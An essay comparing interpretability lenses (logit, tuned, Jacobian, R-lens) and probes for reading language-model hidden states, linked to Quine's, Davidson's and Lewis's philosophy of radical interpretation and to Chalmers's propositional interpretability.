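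Much of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens seems to come from capturing what the model might say later, rather than from better coordinates. When the team used only derivatives at the current position, the J-lens did only slightly better than the logit lens, and Nanda concludes that including later positions explains the gap. The any-layer score could still be hiding some benefit from the coordinates, because intermediates tend to persist into late layers, where the logit lens can read them too. Gurnee and colleagues also found that even the single-position version reads better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

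The difference also appears in a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens gives *been*, *not* and *a* in the lower layers shown, and *spider* only after layer 26. With the J-lens, *spiders* appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24. The J-lens may only work above a certain model size, since a LessWrong post, *J-Lens*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2.

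### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

On the Mars question, the J-lens gives *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* as the layers go up. The tuned lens gives *red* from 38% of the way through the network onwards. It also lists *Mars* at some layers, but ranks it below its predictions of the output. The logit lens shows *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but before 58% of the way through it returns fragments such as *vah* and *valea*.

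The tuned lens may output an early *red* before the model has worked out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens detects what kind of token is coming and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. It could therefore output *red* from a state that shows only that the question is about a colour.

Nanda explains the difference between the lenses as one between regression and derivatives. The tuned lens roughly does regression, which finds whatever in the final state correlates with a given middle state, including concepts that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which describe the effect of an infinitesimal change. Such a change is too small to trigger the further processing that a strong concept would, so the lens shows the concept itself.

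A theorem that Yan and colleagues apply to the J-lens complicates this account. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and $f$ is the function that the later layers compute from them, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope least-squares regression would find. So if the states are Gaussian, the average derivative equals the regression slope, however nonlinear $f$ is. Nanda's explanation can hold only if the states are not Gaussian or the final state depends on something besides $h$.

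Both conditions are plausible. Suppose the amount of *spider* in a state is 0 in most texts and 10 in a few. Later layers keep that amount and add 20 to *eight* whenever *spider* exceeds 5. A tiny change at 0 or 10 never crosses 5, so the average derivative from *spider* to *eight* is zero. In the texts where *spider* is 10, the J-lens therefore gives *spider* 10 and *eight* 0. A straight line through the two groups of texts has a slope of 2, so regression gives *eight* 20 and ranks it above *spider*. If the amounts followed a bell curve instead, some texts would lie near 5. Their large derivatives would count in the average, and the two methods would agree. The J-lens's advantage here depends on concepts being absent most of the time and strong when they occur, which is how interpretability researchers commonly picture them.

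The other condition concerns the rest of the text. Final states depend on every earlier position, so a regression on one position's state also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany that state at other positions. The derivative leaves those correlations out because it is taken with the other positions' states at that layer held fixed. Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens from average states, without derivatives, and it too sometimes jumped to the answer. This fits the view that the problem comes from learning from correlations rather than from some detail of how the tuned lens is trained.

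### Are early states merely rotated?

The tuned lens fails in another way in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its direction for a token has a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's direction for the same token, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant $b_\ell$, the two readouts became almost identical. The matrix was effectively the identity, and the tuned lens's better predictions came entirely from the constant. Because the constant is the same for every input, it can reflect which words are common in general but carries no information about the text the model is processing.

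This counts against one version of the rotation explanation, in which early states already contain the final prediction but are rotated. If they did, some matrix would rotate them back, and training would have strongly favored it. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, far less than a quarter turn. The maps start as the identity, so short training could explain some of why they changed so little, but it is unlikely to have missed a large and easy gain.

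The result is much weaker evidence about content other than the next token. An early state could hold *spider* in rotated coordinates at a position where the next word is *is*. Undoing that rotation would not improve the prediction of *is*, so the tuned lens's training does not reward learning to do it. In later layers, learned maps do recover something, such as part of the prediction that $W_U$ had missed in Oskin's legible transformers.

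Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested the coordinate explanation in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He took the average difference between hidden states with and without worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms or plurals, and added it to the state for a new prompt. In some cases the model could then do the task, even though the logit lens had almost never ranked the right answer in its top ten at any layer before the addition. A tuned lens closed this gap in only one of 14 cases, and Nadaf concludes that differing coordinates do not explain it.

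That conclusion is too strong, because the $A_\ell$ in this version was diagonal. It could stretch or shrink each entry of the state, and $b_\ell$ could shift it, but no diagonal matrix can turn (0, 2) into (2, 0). The test makes differences of scale and origin an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out rotations. Some of these states may also have contained no answer until the added vector led the model to compute one.

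### Probes and control tasks

A probe avoids the coordinate problem because it learns its direction from the layer it reads. However, its labels have to isolate the property it is meant to detect. If every Spanish passage in the dataset is about Spain, a probe for Spanish may be detecting the topic rather than the language.

Even with good labels, a probe's high accuracy can mislead. For example, a large enough probe could accurately predict whether a word has an even number of letters, even if no layer of the model counts letters. If the hidden state identifies the word, the probe could memorise the answer for each word during its own training.

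Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks to expose this, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose that the real task is to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. The control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps it in all contexts, so that *cat* might always get label 7. Grammar is no help with such labels, and the probe has to memorise them. The measure of interest is

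$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real labels and 92% on the random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on the real labels would be weak evidence that the states represent grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on this task. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but substantially less selective.

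Hewitt and Liang's method of measuring a probe's selectivity has its critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a prompt that gets the model itself to produce the labels. This approach reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones, so by Hewitt and Liang's measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared. The paper's other tests indicated the opposite. It attributes the conflict to the measure's assumption that hidden states cannot encode a random labelling. States that clearly identify each word make such a labelling easy to learn, so high accuracy on random labels may reflect the states as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the states, with whatever the probe has to learn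 adding to the total. According to the paper, this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

None of these controls tests whether the *model* uses the property. They compare a probe's performance on different labels without involving the model's later layers, so a highly selective probe can still detect something that no later layer uses.

Control tasks can catch false successes. Nadaf trained small neural networks as probes to find the answers that the logit lens had missed. They succeeded in five of ten cases, and no decoder he tried found the answer in the other five. On a task about the colours of objects, the probes had the right colour in their top ten more than 82% of the time. The control showed that they were exploiting how common each colour was among the answers, and Nadaf rejected six apparent successes. The constant in the tuned lens raises the same problem, and removing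 it, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is a similar control.

### The first third of the layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, all three lenses return noise, and their outputs differ from one another. Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. These layers may still be doing low-level processing of the input and contain nothing the model could put into words. Or they may contain such things in a geometry the J-lens fails to read, because the average Jacobian has to span so many layers.

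One of their experiments suggests that something in the model does change at this depth. They replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state followed the blend smoothly. From about layer 38, where J-lens readouts become coherent, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement, which did not use a lens, shows that the model settles on an interpretation at around that depth, but a state can carry information before then. When the name was not blended, the country appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers.

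Other evidence points to the lens. In the early layers, the J-lens directions for the whole vocabulary occupy a small part of the available space, which makes words hard to tell apart. Yan and colleagues estimated the error in Qwen3-8B from treating nonlinear functions as linear and the error from non-Gaussian states. Both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-Lens*, tried to reduce that error. They kept the J-lens procedure but changed how derivatives pass back through the model. Their R-lens treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, treats each MLP's nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier, and splits credit evenly between two quantities that an MLP multiplies. They scored the lenses by the share of layers at which the intermediate ranks in the top ten, which is stricter than counting a hit at any layer. The R-lens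 did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models but did better on all the others, and its lead was greatest on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens shows *Japan* at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. In the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows *basketball* at "Jordan" at layer 4, and the J-lens at layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks *Italy* first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th. Blank and colleagues conclude that it is "clearly false" that early layers have nothing to surface.

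The J-lens probably does miss readable content in the larger open models, but it is less clear what kind of content this is. Many of the readings from early layers are close associates of the current word, such as *Japan* for "sushi" or *fifth* for "fourth". A word's input vector may already point partly towards its associates, before the model has done any computation. The R-lens ablations are better evidence that the model uses the content. On 30 two-step questions, removing R-lens directions usually reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens directions. But that test covered the first half of the layers, so it can't show the effect of the first third alone.

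Probes also find information in early layers. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) trained them on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers. At layer 3, a linear probe identified one of four directions with 57.8% accuracy at random positions and 69.6% at positions that the J-lens had singled out, compared with 25% by chance. But a probe can detect information even if that information would never make the model more likely to say a word, so these results leave open whether early layers hold verbalisable content beyond properties of the current word.

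The table lists what each method presupposes. For all of them, showing that the model uses what they find takes a separate intervention.

| Method | Source of its directions | What it presupposes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The rows of $W_U$, unchanged | The layer shares the output layer's coordinates, and later layers do not respond to the state | Unrelated or misleading words, especially in early layers |
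| Tuned lens | An affine map fitted to the model's final prediction | One map suits every text, and whatever helps to predict the next token is what the state carries | Shows the answer in place of the steps towards it; in early layers, ignores the input |
| Jacobian lens | The average derivative of present and later final states | Small changes stand in for the whole state, one average suits every context, and the content disposes the model to say its word | Noise in early layers; misses effects that cancel out across contexts |
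| R-lens | The same average, with altered derivatives | As for the Jacobian lens, and the alterations remove more error than signal | May present associates of the current word as intermediate steps |
| Probe | Labelled examples from the same layer | The labels isolate the property, and the probe does not do the work itself | Detects a correlated property, or one that the model never uses |

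## Radical interpretation, charity and the reading of hidden states

On the question about the colour of the fourth planet, the Jacobian lens reads a middle state as *Mars* and the tuned lens reads it as *red*, and there is no dictionary of hidden states to check them against. Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem since 1960. They ask how anyone could work out what a speaker means with no dictionary, interpreter or shared language to start from, and whether the evidence could ever leave only one answer. Several rely on the principle of charity, which is roughly the rule of preferring interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right. If lenses rely on it too, the words they print depend on the reader's assumptions as well as the model.

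### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. The linguist can observe only what reaches the speakers' senses and what they then do and say. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess.

The linguist would learn little more by listening alone. Suppose the language also has words for "animal" and "white". A speaker volunteers one remark at a time, so the linguist may never hear the word for "animal" while a rabbit is in view. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. At first, the linguist also has to guess which words mean yes and no. One way to test a guess is to repeat a speaker's own remark back to him, since he will presumably agree with it.

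Quine used such answers to define the part of meaning that this evidence can establish. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, consists of all the patterns of sensory stimulation that would prompt the speaker to agree with the sentence and, as a separate class, all those that would prompt him to disagree. Quine chose stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. "Gavagai" and "rabbit" match if they have the same stimulus meaning for their speakers.

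But "gavagai" could also refer to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to rabbit parts that are still attached. Anyone who sees a rabbit sees those too, so the stimulus meaning is the same in all three cases. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces a passage in which Quine writes that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

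Quine's general thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that two systems for translating a language can both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still not be equivalent (EBSCO, *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*). Asking which translation makes the speakers right more often doesn't help. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, describes Quine as holding that replacing rabbits with their stages or parts hardly changes which sentences count as true.

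Rotating a model's middle layers creates a similar situation, since the outputs stay the same while the logit lens prints different words. Unlike Quine's linguist, an interpretability researcher can also examine the weights.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

The American philosopher Donald Davidson extended Quine's problem to belief in his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation". He asked what evidence could let someone understand another person's speech. Gross writes in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that Davidson's answer starts from which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain that an interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses.

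Whether a person holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means and on what the person believes, so an interpreter who knows only that the person holds it true can't work out either one without assuming something about the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker mostly believes what is true, and to work out the meaning from there. Davidson (1974) gives an example in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) He may have mistaken one boat for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. So you assume his belief about the boat is true and change your view of what his word means.

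With an unknown language, the interpreter does this for all the sentences together, assigning truth conditions so that, as far as possible, the sentences speakers hold true are ones the interpreter also thinks are true. The interpreter also considers simplicity and allows for errors that can be explained. Davidson took the name "charity" from N. L. Wilson, who had used the idea in 1959 to decide what a proper name refers to. Davidson later called the name a misnomer because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. He held that interpreters cannot choose whether to apply charity (it is "not an option"), because nothing can count as a mistake until they have matched up a good many sentences on which both sides agree.

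A crude version of charity would force too much agreement. Suppose fog hides part of the boat, so that anyone would take it for a yawl. Giving "yawl" a new meaning would make your friend's remark true, but an ordinary mistake is a better explanation. Richard Grandy proposed a rival, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, interpreters should attribute to a speaker the beliefs and desires they think they would have themselves in the same circumstances. You would therefore attribute the mistake to your friend, since you would have made it too. Davidson's charity gives the same result here by making an exception for explicable errors, which the principle of humanity covers in the rule itself.

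### Lewis starts from the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, poses a larger problem. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history, the state of every particle in his body and what would cause what. From these facts we are to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Lewis wants to know how physical facts determine facts about the mind, and he uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question, not to propose a practical task.

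Lewis proposes six principles, drawn from common sense about persons, to connect the physical facts about a person with their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words. The table pairs each principle with its nearest counterpart for a hidden state. The counterparts are loose, and Lewis did not have this application in mind.

| Lewis's principle | What it requires for Karl | Nearest counterpart for a hidden state |
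|---|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and desires what he ought to, given his evidence and training | The reading suits the text and what earlier layers have computed |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | The reading helps to explain the output |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to aim to speak the truth and expect it of each other | None |
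| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the meaning of every sentence | One matrix per layer serves for every text |
| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes | A state that carries a concept makes the model more likely to output its word |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours | A token means the same in a readout as in the model's ordinary output |

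The Jacobian lens relies mainly on the counterpart of Manifestation, since it scores a word by the state's average effect on the model's saying it. Generativity also matters more than one might expect, because a lens uses the same matrix for every text, so a researcher can't adjust the translation to suit each prompt.

Lewis refines charity to allow for error. Karl should believe roughly what our own way of learning from evidence would have led us to believe given his evidence, including any mistakes. This is closer to Grandy's principle than to simple agreement. Lewis also prefers to work out Karl's attitudes from all his behaviour and evidence, with no special attention to speech, and only then to ask what his words mean. He suspects that Davidson's problem is badly indeterminate by itself, even if the full problem has a fairly determinate solution.

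Lewis says that if someone proved that two different solutions both satisfied every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He makes an exception for how sentences divide into parts and what those parts mean, where he finds Quine's examples hard to resist. A lens returns only parts of sentences, which is where even Lewis expects some indeterminacy.

In a later correction, *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) argues that we should interpret Karl's kind and not Karl alone. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the causal role that state plays in calculators of that model. It still counts as storing that number in a defective calculator where it plays a different role.

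Similarly, the Jacobian lens reads a direction by its average effect, even in a prompt where the direction has an unusual effect. By Lewis's standard, the reading is still correct if such exceptions are rare. But a researcher investigating one strange answer may be looking for such an exception, which can't be seen in the average.

If several schemes of interpretation tie for best but conflict, one option Lewis considers is to accept only what they agree on. This suggests giving more weight to a word that several lenses show. On the planet question, all three lenses list *Mars* somewhere in the network. But they all end with the same unembedding matrix, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

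### Could a language be wholly untranslatable?

Some philosophers and historians of science have held that people in different cultures or periods think in terms that do not translate into ours. Davidson argues that we could never judge whether this is so. He treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that translate into one another. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language we could not translate to any significant extent.

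A quick argument against the possibility of a language we could not interpret is that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs more support. He therefore looks for a way to test whether something is a language without relying on translation.

One candidate is that a language *organises* reality or experience. But organising something means arranging the things in it, as one arranges the shoes and shirts in a closet, and picking out those things takes familiar concepts. The other candidate is that a language *fits* the evidence. Fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". Here Davidson draws on the logician Alfred Tarski. According to Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield a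 statement of this form for each sentence $s$:

$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

where $p$ is $s$ itself or, if $s$ is in a foreign language, its translation into ours. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation, so this test isn't independent either.

Davidson also rejects the idea of partly different schemes. A local breakdown in translation makes sense only against a background of successful translation. Even then, no evidence forces us to say that the speakers have different concepts rather than different beliefs. He argues that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he does not conclude that everyone shares one scheme.

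Critics have attacked several steps in Davidson's argument. Nicholas Rescher objects that believers in alternative schemes need not accept translatability as the test of whether something is a language. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refutes only one notion of a scheme, taken from Quine, which equates a scheme with a language whose sentences its speakers hold true. Wang holds that conceptual relativism never depended on that notion, so the idea of alternative schemes survives the refutation. Wang also considers the principle of charity untenable. Quine replied that where he had written of a very alien scheme, he would be content to speak of a language that is awkward or baffling to translate.

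Davidson's argument doesn't carry over to hidden states, because researchers can test for content without translating it. They can replace a state with one from another prompt and see whether the answer changes. They can also test whether a learned map recovers part of the prediction from a layer where the unembedding matrix recovers almost nothing, as happened in Oskin's legible transformers. So a layer could have content even if no lens could read it, which Davidson's argument would rule out.

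Davidson's point about local breakdowns holds up better. Blank and colleagues could tell that the Jacobian lens missed *Japan* at the word "sushi" because answering the question plainly required that step and both lenses detected it in later layers. Without that background, they would have had little reason to call the early readout a failure.

### The argument that a lens is an act of charity

The case for treating a lens as charitable interpretation has four premises:

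- Nothing in a model's design determines what a direction in a middle layer stands for.
- A lens treats a middle state as if it were already in the output layer's language, much as we take a neighbour's words to mean what ours do.
- Other assignments of words to states would fit the data equally well.
- The principle that favours the lens's assignment over its rivals is charity, because it makes the middle layers come out as sensible by our standards.

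If all this is right, the words on the screen rest on a rule of interpretation and not on the data alone.

The claim about the model's design is true, since any alignment between middle layers and the output has to come from training. Still, a language model is a much easier case than Quine's, because its outputs are in a language the researcher already speaks, and at the last layer the unembedding matrix serves as a dictionary in which every row belongs to a known token. It is unclear how many layers back that dictionary still applies.

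The comparison with a neighbour fits the logit lens well, and Davidson explains why familiar words can mislead. He imagines a minister who tells people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions and intentions. Someone might adopt the new terms but use them exactly as he had used the old ones. So hearing familiar words does not establish that they have their familiar meanings. The problem is worse with a lens, because it can print only familiar words.

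The comparison does not fit the Jacobian lens, which uses the model's own later layers to translate the state. Reading with the tuned lens is in one way more charitable than reading with either of the others. If we think of the final layer as the interpreter, training the tuned lens applies the crudest form of charity, which is to maximise agreement with the interpreter.

The tuned lens also goes wrong in the way crude charity does when it reads *red* into a state too early, like a teacher who credits a child with the answer halfway through a sum. The principle of humanity would rule this out, because under it we would attribute to a layer only what we could expect from the text and the computation so far.

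Whether other assignments fit equally well depends on what counts as data. If only the outputs count, they do, as the rotated layers show. But suppose two researchers can also change the states. In the three-token example, one takes (2, 0) to mean *cat*, while the other applies a quarter turn before reading and takes it to mean *dog*. If someone adds (1, 0) to the state, the first expects the final score of *cat* to rise, and the second expects the score of *dog* to rise. They can test these predictions by running the model with the changed state.

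Like the linguist's questions, this intervention distinguishes between readings that fit the observations equally well. Swap experiments do this in real models by replacing one concept's direction with another's. Davidson's interpreter can't see inside a speaker's head. Lewis's interpreter would know the result of every such experiment in advance, because the facts about Karl include what depends causally on what. Research on hidden states is therefore closer to Lewis's problem than to Davidson's.

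Even so, several readings of a state can still fit the evidence equally well. A state that raises the score of *Mars* could be about the planet, about whatever is fourth from the Sun, or about a coming use of the word "Mars". In most prompts these occur together, just as rabbits occur with rabbit stages. Well-chosen prompts can separate some of them. For instance, a prompt about the Roman god can separate the planet from the coming use of the word. No experiment on the model would show whether *rabbit* refers to rabbits or to their stages, but the English word has the same problem, so this is not a special objection to lenses. Translating a state into whole sentences doesn't settle which reading is right either, since another model can rebuild the state as accurately from a false description as from a true one.

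The last premise fails. Davidson holds that it makes no sense to suppose charity could lead us into massive error, because without charity there would be no interpretation that could be wrong. But the coordinate assumption can lead to massive error, and does in the early layers of many models. It is a hypothesis about what training produces, and experiments have supported it in some layers and counted against it in others. When we use the Jacobian lens to correct a logit lens reading, we do so because of a measured effect, not because we want the layer to make sense.

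Davidson's principle also applies to sentences that a speaker holds true, and a hidden state is not a sentence. A lens reads the state as a word such as *Mars*, which is neither true nor false, so there are no truths to maximise. The tuned lens is trained to maximise agreement with the model's output, whether or not that output is true. If a model is about to answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the lens's training favours reading the state as *Sydney*, whereas a charitable interpreter would look for *Canberra*.

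### From words to beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should look for a system's propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or supposing that something is the case, or wanting it to be. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters a great deal whether the proposition is a goal, a belief or a supposition. To avoid disputes about whether AI has a mind, Chalmers also allows attitudes in a generalised sense, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

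He presents this project as a successor to radical interpretation. On his account, Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour and Lewis's from physical facts. AI allows a third version, *computational interpretation*, which starts from a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter was a fiction, but researchers can know nearly all such facts about a neural network. The long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

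To justify an entry in such a log, Chalmers draws on two kinds of principle from theories of mental content. Information principles base a state's content on what the state correlates with, and use principles base it on what the state goes on to do. Philosophers widely believe that neither is enough alone. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions provide evidence about use. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and used probes to find where it represented each square. When they changed the state for a black tile into the one for a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

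The Jacobian lens is mainly a use method in this sense. To show that one of its directions also tracks the right subject, a researcher needs texts whose content is already known. Chalmers mentions a further condition, drawn from Harding's work, that a state must be able to misrepresent. An interpreter who always chose the reading that made a state correct would never find a misrepresentation.

At best, a lens gives what Chalmers calls concept logging. It could list *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France* without showing who lives where. Chalmers reports that Feng and colleagues got from concepts to propositions by training separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. The combined method could return the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

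Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that such tools are too coarse to identify attitudes. People can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. For example, an engineer may design a bridge as though the worst storm in a century were coming next year. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide action and have to fit together to some extent. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence. To tell them apart, researchers have to observe a system in many situations while changing the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want to combine internal methods with severe tests of behaviour across contexts.

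They also worry that researchers find the concepts they already had in mind. In Othello, labelling the squares as black or white gives very different results from labelling them as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, if the two coincide throughout its training data. This is Quine's problem again, because the two labels agree on every example, just as "rabbit" and "rabbit part" fit the same observations.

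The point about acceptance is persuasive, and it applies even more strongly to a lens, which gives no attitude. But behaviour would have helped very little in the Othello case. Players normally alternate, so anyone who knows how many moves have been made can convert one set of labels into the other, and both sets predict the same play. Only the network's internal states could show which set fitted them better.

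### Explanatory optimism

The expectation that networks make sense at all might also seem like a form of charity. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn and use to generalise to new data. They call this expectation the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, cannot succeed without it.

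Charity and explanatory optimism both lead investigators to expect that what they study will make sense. But if we found speakers wrong about nearly everything, Davidson would say that we had failed to interpret them, whereas if explanatory optimism were false, networks would work just as well and we would fail to understand them. Explanatory optimism also gives no reason to read a state as *Mars* rather than *red*, since the two readings are equally easy to understand.

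Ayonrinde and Jaburi do offer a standard that could decide between them. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. If $s_i$ is what the explanation predicts at layer $i$ and $x_i$ is the model's actual activation, then over the inputs in question

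$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for each layer } i$$

One possible explanation of the answer *red* is that the model identifies the planet and then looks up its colour. Another is that it recognises a question about colour and names a common colour. Both would produce *red*, but only the first predicts that a middle layer represents Mars. A list of words from a lens gives the steps but not the computation that leads from one to the next, so it is not yet an explanation in this sense. The researcher has to add a claim such as "later layers look up the colour of whichever planet the state represents", which predicts how swapping the planet will change the answer.

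Explanatory optimism covers only the algorithms that generalise, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. This could encourage researchers to assign everything they can't read to those other categories, in which case no result could count against the conjecture. A fair test needs another way to tell which parts of a network generalise, such as removing each part and measuring performance on new data.

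### Charitable habits in reading lens output

Charity has the most influence after the lens has produced a grid of words, when someone decides which of them to believe. Davidson's interpreter has to account for everything a speaker holds true, whereas a person reading the lens's output can ignore the words that do not fit.

The most obvious way to do this is to report only the layers that make sense. In a grid of 250 words, a *particular* one would rarely appear by luck, but a charitable reader also accepts related words, such as *orbit* or *rocket* for Mars. If 200 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 would seem relevant, the chance that 250 random draws include at least one is

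$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{250} \approx 0.39$$

With 1,000 acceptable tokens, it rises to about 0.92. Neighbouring layers often repeat the same words, which would lower these figures, but a relevant word somewhere in the grid is still weak evidence.

The best protection is to choose the words and layers before looking. It also helps to run the same count on unrelated prompts, since words about planets should appear less often when the prompt is about cheese. Scoring the share of layers that show a word, as Blank and colleagues did, reduces the effect of a word appearing in a single layer by chance. For readings that no one could have specified in advance, researchers can ask people to match the word lists to the prompts without telling them which belong together.

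Researchers also tend to complete word fragments. When the last layer ranked *co* first after "actor: actress, pilot:", the natural reading was the start of "copilot". At the last layer, a researcher can check this by adding *co* to the prompt and letting the model continue. In a middle layer, the same fragment might belong to "cook", "coach" or "company". If a researcher uses the prompt to choose "copilot" and then cites "copilot" as evidence of how the model understood the prompt, the reasoning is circular.

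Letting the model continue is less useful for a middle layer, because it shows what usually follows *co* in the output rather than what the earlier state carried. A better control is to have someone complete the fragment without seeing the prompt. Researchers can also count fragments as misses unless a whole word with the same meaning ranks highly. That rule will sometimes be too strict, particularly for rare words that the vocabulary always splits, so it makes sense to report results both with and without fragments.

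It can also be a mistake to dismiss unreadable fragments such as *vah* and *valea* as noise. We ignore coughs and false starts in conversation, usually with good reason, but a blank or garbled readout may reflect the method's limits, as the Jacobian lens's failure to read *Japan* in early layers shows.

Researchers can test such a reading in two ways. They can read the same layer with a method that does not depend on the unembedding matrix, such as a probe, and use a control task to check that the probe has not learned the answer by itself. They can also replace the state with one from a different prompt and see whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on something in the state, though this could be grammatical information or a word's position in the sentence rather than the concept the researcher was looking for.

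## What a high-scoring word says about a state

Researchers can confirm a reading in all of these ways and still misunderstand it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered *8*. In the middle layers the Jacobian lens showed *spider*, a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If *spider* scores highest for a state, that could mean any of the following:

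- Prediction: the model is about to say "spider".
- Disposition: the state would make the model likelier to say "spider" in some context.
- Content: the state represents spiders.

The prediction reading is false here because the model is about to output *8*. The meaning assumption requires the content reading, which doesn't follow from either of the other two readings.

### What each lens measures

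Training makes the tuned lens forecast the next token, so a high score from it supports the prediction reading. A high logit lens score supports a conditional version of that reading, that the model would output the word if the remaining layers added nothing. A high Jacobian lens score supports the disposition reading, because this lens averages a state's effect on present and later words over many unrelated texts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens's direction for a token as the one along which a small change to the state raises that token's score fastest, on average across contexts.

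No lens's definition supports the content reading. A state about cobwebs or Halloween could also make "spider" more likely in an average text. In a game where the player has to describe a spider without naming it, a state might represent spiders but make the word less likely.

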